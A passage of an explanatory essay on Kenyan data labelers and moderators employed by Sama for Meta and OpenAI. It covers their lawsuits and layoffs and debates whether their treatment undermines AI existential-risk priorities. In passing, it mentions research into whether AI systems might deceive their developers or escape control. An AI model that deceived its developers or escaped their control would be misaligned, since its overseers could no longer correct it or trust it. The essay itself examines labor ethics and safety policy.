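It is harder to establish how much illness the job caused. The psychiatric reports filed in the case in 2024 cover only people who were already suing, with no comparison group such as moderators outside the lawsuit or migrants in other jobs in Nairobi. Such reports can support an individual's claim for damages, but they cannot show what share of all moderators became ill, and they are poor at separating the effects of the job from everything else that happened to the claimants. Some claimants are refugees, others followed a war at home through the posts they reviewed, and all of them faced losing their jobs in 2023, which for many also meant losing their right to stay in Kenya.

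A clear diagnosis can still leave the cause in dispute. In October 2021 a consultant psychiatrist examined Yilma and diagnosed insomnia. He linked it to the irregular hours she slept because of her shifts, not to the content she had seen, and recommended day shifts. By his account the illness was still work-related, but better scheduling could have prevented it without any change to the content.

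### New disputes in 2026

Sama's annotation contract with Meta continued after the notice of January 2023. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). This was probably the annotation contract, since Sama had given up moderation three years earlier. Sama said it had tried to persuade the client to stay. In 2023 it had told the court that it employed about 3,000 people outside moderation, so the layoffs equal more than a third of that number.

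This time nobody disputes that Meta's decision ended the jobs. But Sama has to give notice and carry out the redundancies under the Employment Act. Unless a court finds that Meta was also an employer, the law treats it as having only ended a contract with a supplier.

Thirty former workers have since sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, as Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them, identified by the code name MAE, accuses the companies of abuse and intimidation, and of dismissing anyone who did not comply. The claim averages 120 million shillings a person, more than twice the fixed damages the 2023 claimants want.

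Parliament could settle by statute whether client companies are liable, without waiting for the courts. The labelers' 2023 petition asked it to extend the Employment Act to outsourced workers. Ongaya had also told government bodies to review the law on digital work and report back to him, but that instruction apparently ceased to have effect along with his other orders. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization that works on technology in Africa, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, doubts that a government eager for outsourcing jobs wants to confront Meta.

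For now, a worker's most secure legal claim is against the outsourcing firm that signed the contract, and that firm may have little money left once the client leaves. In 2023, Sama told the labor court that without Meta's contract it had no moderation income to pay the moderators.

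## Does the case count against the priorities of AI safety?

Whatever the courts decide about liability, critics of AI companies also use the Kenyan work to argue about what AI safety should prioritize. The case counts against work on existential risk only if that work helped cause the harm to the labelers or made other people more likely to overlook it.

### Users' safety at workers' expense

Karen Hao gives the case its broadest interpretation. Her book *Empire of AI* compares OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires, which exploited other people's labor and resources and called it a civilizing mission. She told Hendrix (2025) in the podcast interview *Decolonizing the Future* that empires also rank people. She sees such a ranking in a company that pays researchers millions of dollars and values Okinyi's work at $2 an hour. Hao recalled that OpenAI told her the labeling was necessary for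 its mission to benefit humanity, which made her ask whom the company defines as having humanity.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, criticizes the ideology behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can do. Gebru and Torres link this pursuit to seven movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the values behind the pursuit have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, that discriminatory attitudes persist among those who want AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, since people can develop safety protocols for those.

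The Kenyan case partly supports the claim about accountability. When Perrigo asked about the work, OpenAI spoke of its mission and said that Sama was responsible for pay and counseling. The claim about ideology is harder to support. Sama's Facebook moderators made much the same complaints in the same city, and their work for Meta was cleaning up a social network, which has little to do with AGI. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a defined task. A toxicity classifier is such a system, yet the people who labeled its examples still reported serious harm. Cheap labor and a distant client could explain the conditions in both jobs without any belief about the far future. The comparison weakens Hao's argument less, because she describes a hierarchy across the whole technology industry.

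A defender of existential-risk research could reply that all this counts only against one company's purchasing. Many people in that field study whether AI systems might deceive their developers or escape control, and they don't see filtering sexual text as part of their work. That reply works for an independent researcher who had no part in the contracts, but not for OpenAI. Its spokesperson answered Perrigo's questions about Sama by citing the company's mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and called the filtering "a necessary step". A company that presents the labeling as part of its safety mission has to accept that people will judge the mission partly by how it treated the labelers.

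In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao herself gave a more ordinary motive. She said that OpenAI wanted the filter because it was trying to sell its models more widely, and a chatbot that produced hate speech would have been a public relations crisis. Both motives may have been present, but the more the labeling served a product launch, the less we can conclude from it about people who worry about extinction. Hao also said in the interview that she doesn't believe AI will develop agency of its own, but what happened in Nairobi is not evidence for or against that view of the technology.

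Perrigo draws a narrower conclusion. He told CJR that OpenAI "was right to try and build those protections into the chatbot" but called the outsourcing firm's handling of the work a shame. When asked whether the arrangement was a new form of colonialism, he said not necessarily, but that it benefited from historical inequities of power.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe hide the workers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the risks of language models. The four objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute,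 DAIR. They wrote that AI's harms are "real and present" and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and "preventing exploitative labor practices". They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered discussion toward imagined digital minds.

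The argument holds only if public and political attention is limited and warnings about catastrophe divert some of it from people such as the labelers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal claims behind it. For instance, ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI than talk of extinction. But the paper accepts that technology executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from current harms.

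Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with opening text about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that what each group read would differ only in content.

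The headlines about existential risk made participants rate AI's ability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' estimated effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| What participants rated | First result | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Impact of the harms if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
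| Likelihood of the harms within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, only the +0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that fits the distraction argument, narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the larger study in June did not reproduce it. In that study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

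*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose. The harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are also ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and a reader who worries about those may never have thought about data labelers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

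The dates of the Kenyan case don't fit the distraction argument well. The labeling ended a year before the pause letter. The public did not know about it mainly because the companies had not disclosed it, and OpenAI does not name its outsourcing firms. *TIME*'s article appeared in January 2023. The union vote, *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting and the petition to parliament followed between May and July, just after the pause letter and around the time AI executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. The workers gained attention at the same time as warnings of catastrophe did, although they might have gained more without those warnings. If Kenya's parliament ignored the petition, it more likely did so to keep outsourcing jobs than because of an American open letter.

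There is better evidence of neglect inside the institutions that now work on AI safety. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo, a Kenyan researcher who sits on the technical committee drafting her country's AI policy, describes their agenda after the first UN dialogue on AI governance. She says government safety institutes concentrate on whether models can deceive people, help with weapons or carry out cyberattacks. She contrasts these "model risks" with "deployment risks", such as a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers or a medical translation that fails in an African language. Even this wider list leaves out the labelers, whom the work harmed while the system was still being built, so the institutes could correct everything Orembo criticizes and still overlook them.

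### The value of the jobs

Sama says it has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. A defender of the OpenAI contracts could argue that the labelers took the best job open to them, that many were worse off when it ended, and that critics who drive such work away hurt the people they mean to help. Unusually good evidence supports part of this argument.

In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) report a randomized trial they ran in partnership with Sama. It followed 1,115 low-income people aged 18 to 35 who had applied to Sama's free ten-day course in digital work. The researchers randomly assigned 548 to the course and a referral for a job at Sama, 286 to the course alone and 281 to neither. They interviewed the applicants by phone before the course, about 16 months later and again after about two and a half years.

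By the last survey, people given the course and a job referral earned 37% more than the control group, whose average was 13,440 shillings a month. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower than the control group's 30%. They also rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). Women gained most, earning 60% more than women in the control group. The course alone produced no clear gain, so the benefit came from the job. Only about half of those with a referral ever worked at Sama, so the effect on those who did was probably about twice the average.

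People with a referral also worked 22% more hours. Dividing average earnings by average hours suggests that they earned about 12% more per hour, so most of the gain came from more work. The extra work still matters a great deal in a city where work is scarce.

The trial ran from 2017 to 2020, before OpenAI hired Sama. Participants tagged images, classified data and built datasets for clients such as Google and Walmart. *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary from J-PAL, a research center that promotes such trials, lists the same tasks. The trial did not measure how reading descriptions of child abuse for nine hours a day affects workers.

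The trial also did not test the choice the labelers faced, because it compared a job at Sama with whatever else applicants could find. Mathenge was already working at Sama when the company moved him to the OpenAI project, and most of the labelers moved to other Sama projects when it ended. For people in that position, labeling toxic text brought a bonus of about $70 a month, or a little over $3 a working day. That comes to about 5 cents a passage at Sama's quota and 1 to 2 cents at the number workers reported. The benefits of an ordinary Sama job cannot justify the OpenAI work if workers could have had the job without doing that work.

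Terms can be unfair even when they leave a worker better off than her alternatives would. Suppose she can earn $1 an hour elsewhere and her work is worth $10 an hour to the client. Any wage above $1 leaves her better off, but at $1.10 almost all the benefit goes to the companies. The worse her alternatives are, the less the companies have to offer her. Accepting a job also doesn't show that she accepted its risks, unless someone described them to her first. The petitioners said their contracts did not describe the risks.

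The defender's one good answer is that the labelers objected to losing the income when managers announced the end of the OpenAI work, even though they had been reading the material for months and knew exactly what it was. This shows that they preferred the job to its immediate replacement, but not that they could have foreseen how long the effects would last or would have turned down better counseling. It also suggests that canceling the contracts was a poor remedy, since the workers lost the bonus and still had to live with whatever the text had done to them. Automation has the same drawback. Perrigo told CJR that if AI takes over moderation, the people who did it before will lose their jobs.

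### A wealthy Western worry?

"Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In their statement, as quoted by Axbom (2023), she and her coauthors linked the Future of Life Institute to longtermism and to a vision of colonized space and trillions of digital people. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy groups in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", but adds that nobody should dismiss existential risks entirely.

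Some of the people who work on those risks live in Nairobi. The ILINA Program trains African researchers and studies catastrophic risks from AI. Its founder, Cecil Abungu, and two colleagues wrote *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), about how countries of the global South could influence the governance of such risks. They call it a "well-grounded concern" that highly capable AI could pursue goals at odds with human values and cause damage on a global scale. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) returned to the subject for a Canadian think tank in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*.

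The program's recent work looks more specifically at risks to Africa. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) defines a severe risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost a country 5% of its GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic set their economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. Kenya's annual output is somewhat over $100 billion, so an AI failure could wreck the Kenyan economy without reaching the companies' thresholds. Ireri and colleagues also warn that tests designed for Western conditions may miss dangers that arise where infrastructure is fragile and government capacity is weak. They expect African conditions to expose failures that could happen anywhere, and do not claim that misaligned AI would behave differently in Africa.

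This refutes the claim that only Westerners worry about catastrophe, but it does not show that the worry is common in Kenya. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* lists among its topics how to make governments in the global South more concerned about existential risk, which suggests that they are not very concerned now. A critic could add that the field's money and networks are largely Western. The program asked for money to match the stipends that other existential-risk fellowships pay in its crowdfunding appeal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. Funding may help explain why people study a subject, but their arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

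African critics of the safety agenda mostly want to widen it. Orembo calls the risks of frontier models "legitimate concerns" that deserve serious attention. She and Ireri's group both want Africans to test AI systems under African conditions, and differ mainly over which harms to test for first. *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), from Research ICT Africa, where Orembo works, reports calls for an AI safety institute on the continent.

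The labelers have asked for investigations and legal protection at work. None of the demands in their 2023 petition mentioned existential risk. Other data workers describe their cause in terms close to Hao's. In *AI Is African Intelligence*, a 404 Media article about Kenyan data workers who are organizing, one speaker called Apple, Meta and Google's Gemini the "British imperialist companies of today". But a worker can think this of the companies and still want AI to be safe. Okinyi told The Journal that he was "very proud" to have helped keep ChatGPT safe, and that he still asks himself whether his contribution was worth what he received in return.

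### Labor conditions as part of safety

Okinyi's position is close to the view that the two concerns belong together. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Applied to Nairobi, this view means a company should not call a system safe if making it harmed people in ways the company could have prevented.

A practical version of the argument is that tired or distressed labelers make mistakes, which weaken the filter. This is plausible, but nobody has published data from the Sama project that compare working conditions with label quality. A firm might also get accurate labels from miserable people by paying for accuracy, as Sama did. The case for decent conditions is therefore stronger if it rests on what a company owes the people who do its dangerous work.

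OpenAI's supervision of its supplier is more relevant to safety. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had understood the workers to have counseling and other protections. According to TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, it also said that it had first engaged Sama partly because of the firm's commitment to good practices. OpenAI had a reasonable standard in mind, then, but seems to have relied on its supplier to meet it. Outsiders have a similar worry about the precautions against catastrophe that AI companies say they take, which may not exist if nobody checks them. The case shows how little a statement of good intentions can guarantee, though one small contract is thin evidence about how OpenAI handles much larger risks.

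To do better, a laboratory that buys such work would have to:

- write a minimum wage for the labelers into the contract, since a high hourly price for the supplier does not ensure one;
- describe the material to recruits and transferred staff in advance, and let them return to other work without penalty;
- limit the amount of disturbing text per shift and count counseling as paid time;
- pay for treatment that workers need after the project ends;
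- let someone independent of both companies interview the workers and publish the results.

OpenAI could have afforded a higher wage. An extra $5 for each of the roughly 12,000 hours it bought would have added $60,000, or 40%, to what it paid. Ten months after the work ended, the company was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion. Care after the project could cost more than the raise, because trauma can last for years and nobody knows how many labelers would need treatment. Still, at least for a laboratory, these sums are too small to force a choice between its workers and its research on catastrophic risk. Individual researchers and small charities do have to choose, but someone who spends a career on the control of advanced AI does not wrong the labelers by doing so.

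AI laboratories have tended to describe these workers as employees of other companies. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a newspaper report on the people who rate answers from Google's AI. These raters earn more than annotators in Nairobi and far less than the engineers who design the models, and Google responded that its suppliers employ them. OpenAI went a little further in 2023, saying that it sets ethical and wellness standards for its annotators, but it did not say who enforces them. A promise by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would mean more to a labeler in Nairobi if she could read it before taking the job and hold the laboratory to it when the outsourcing firm did not keep it.
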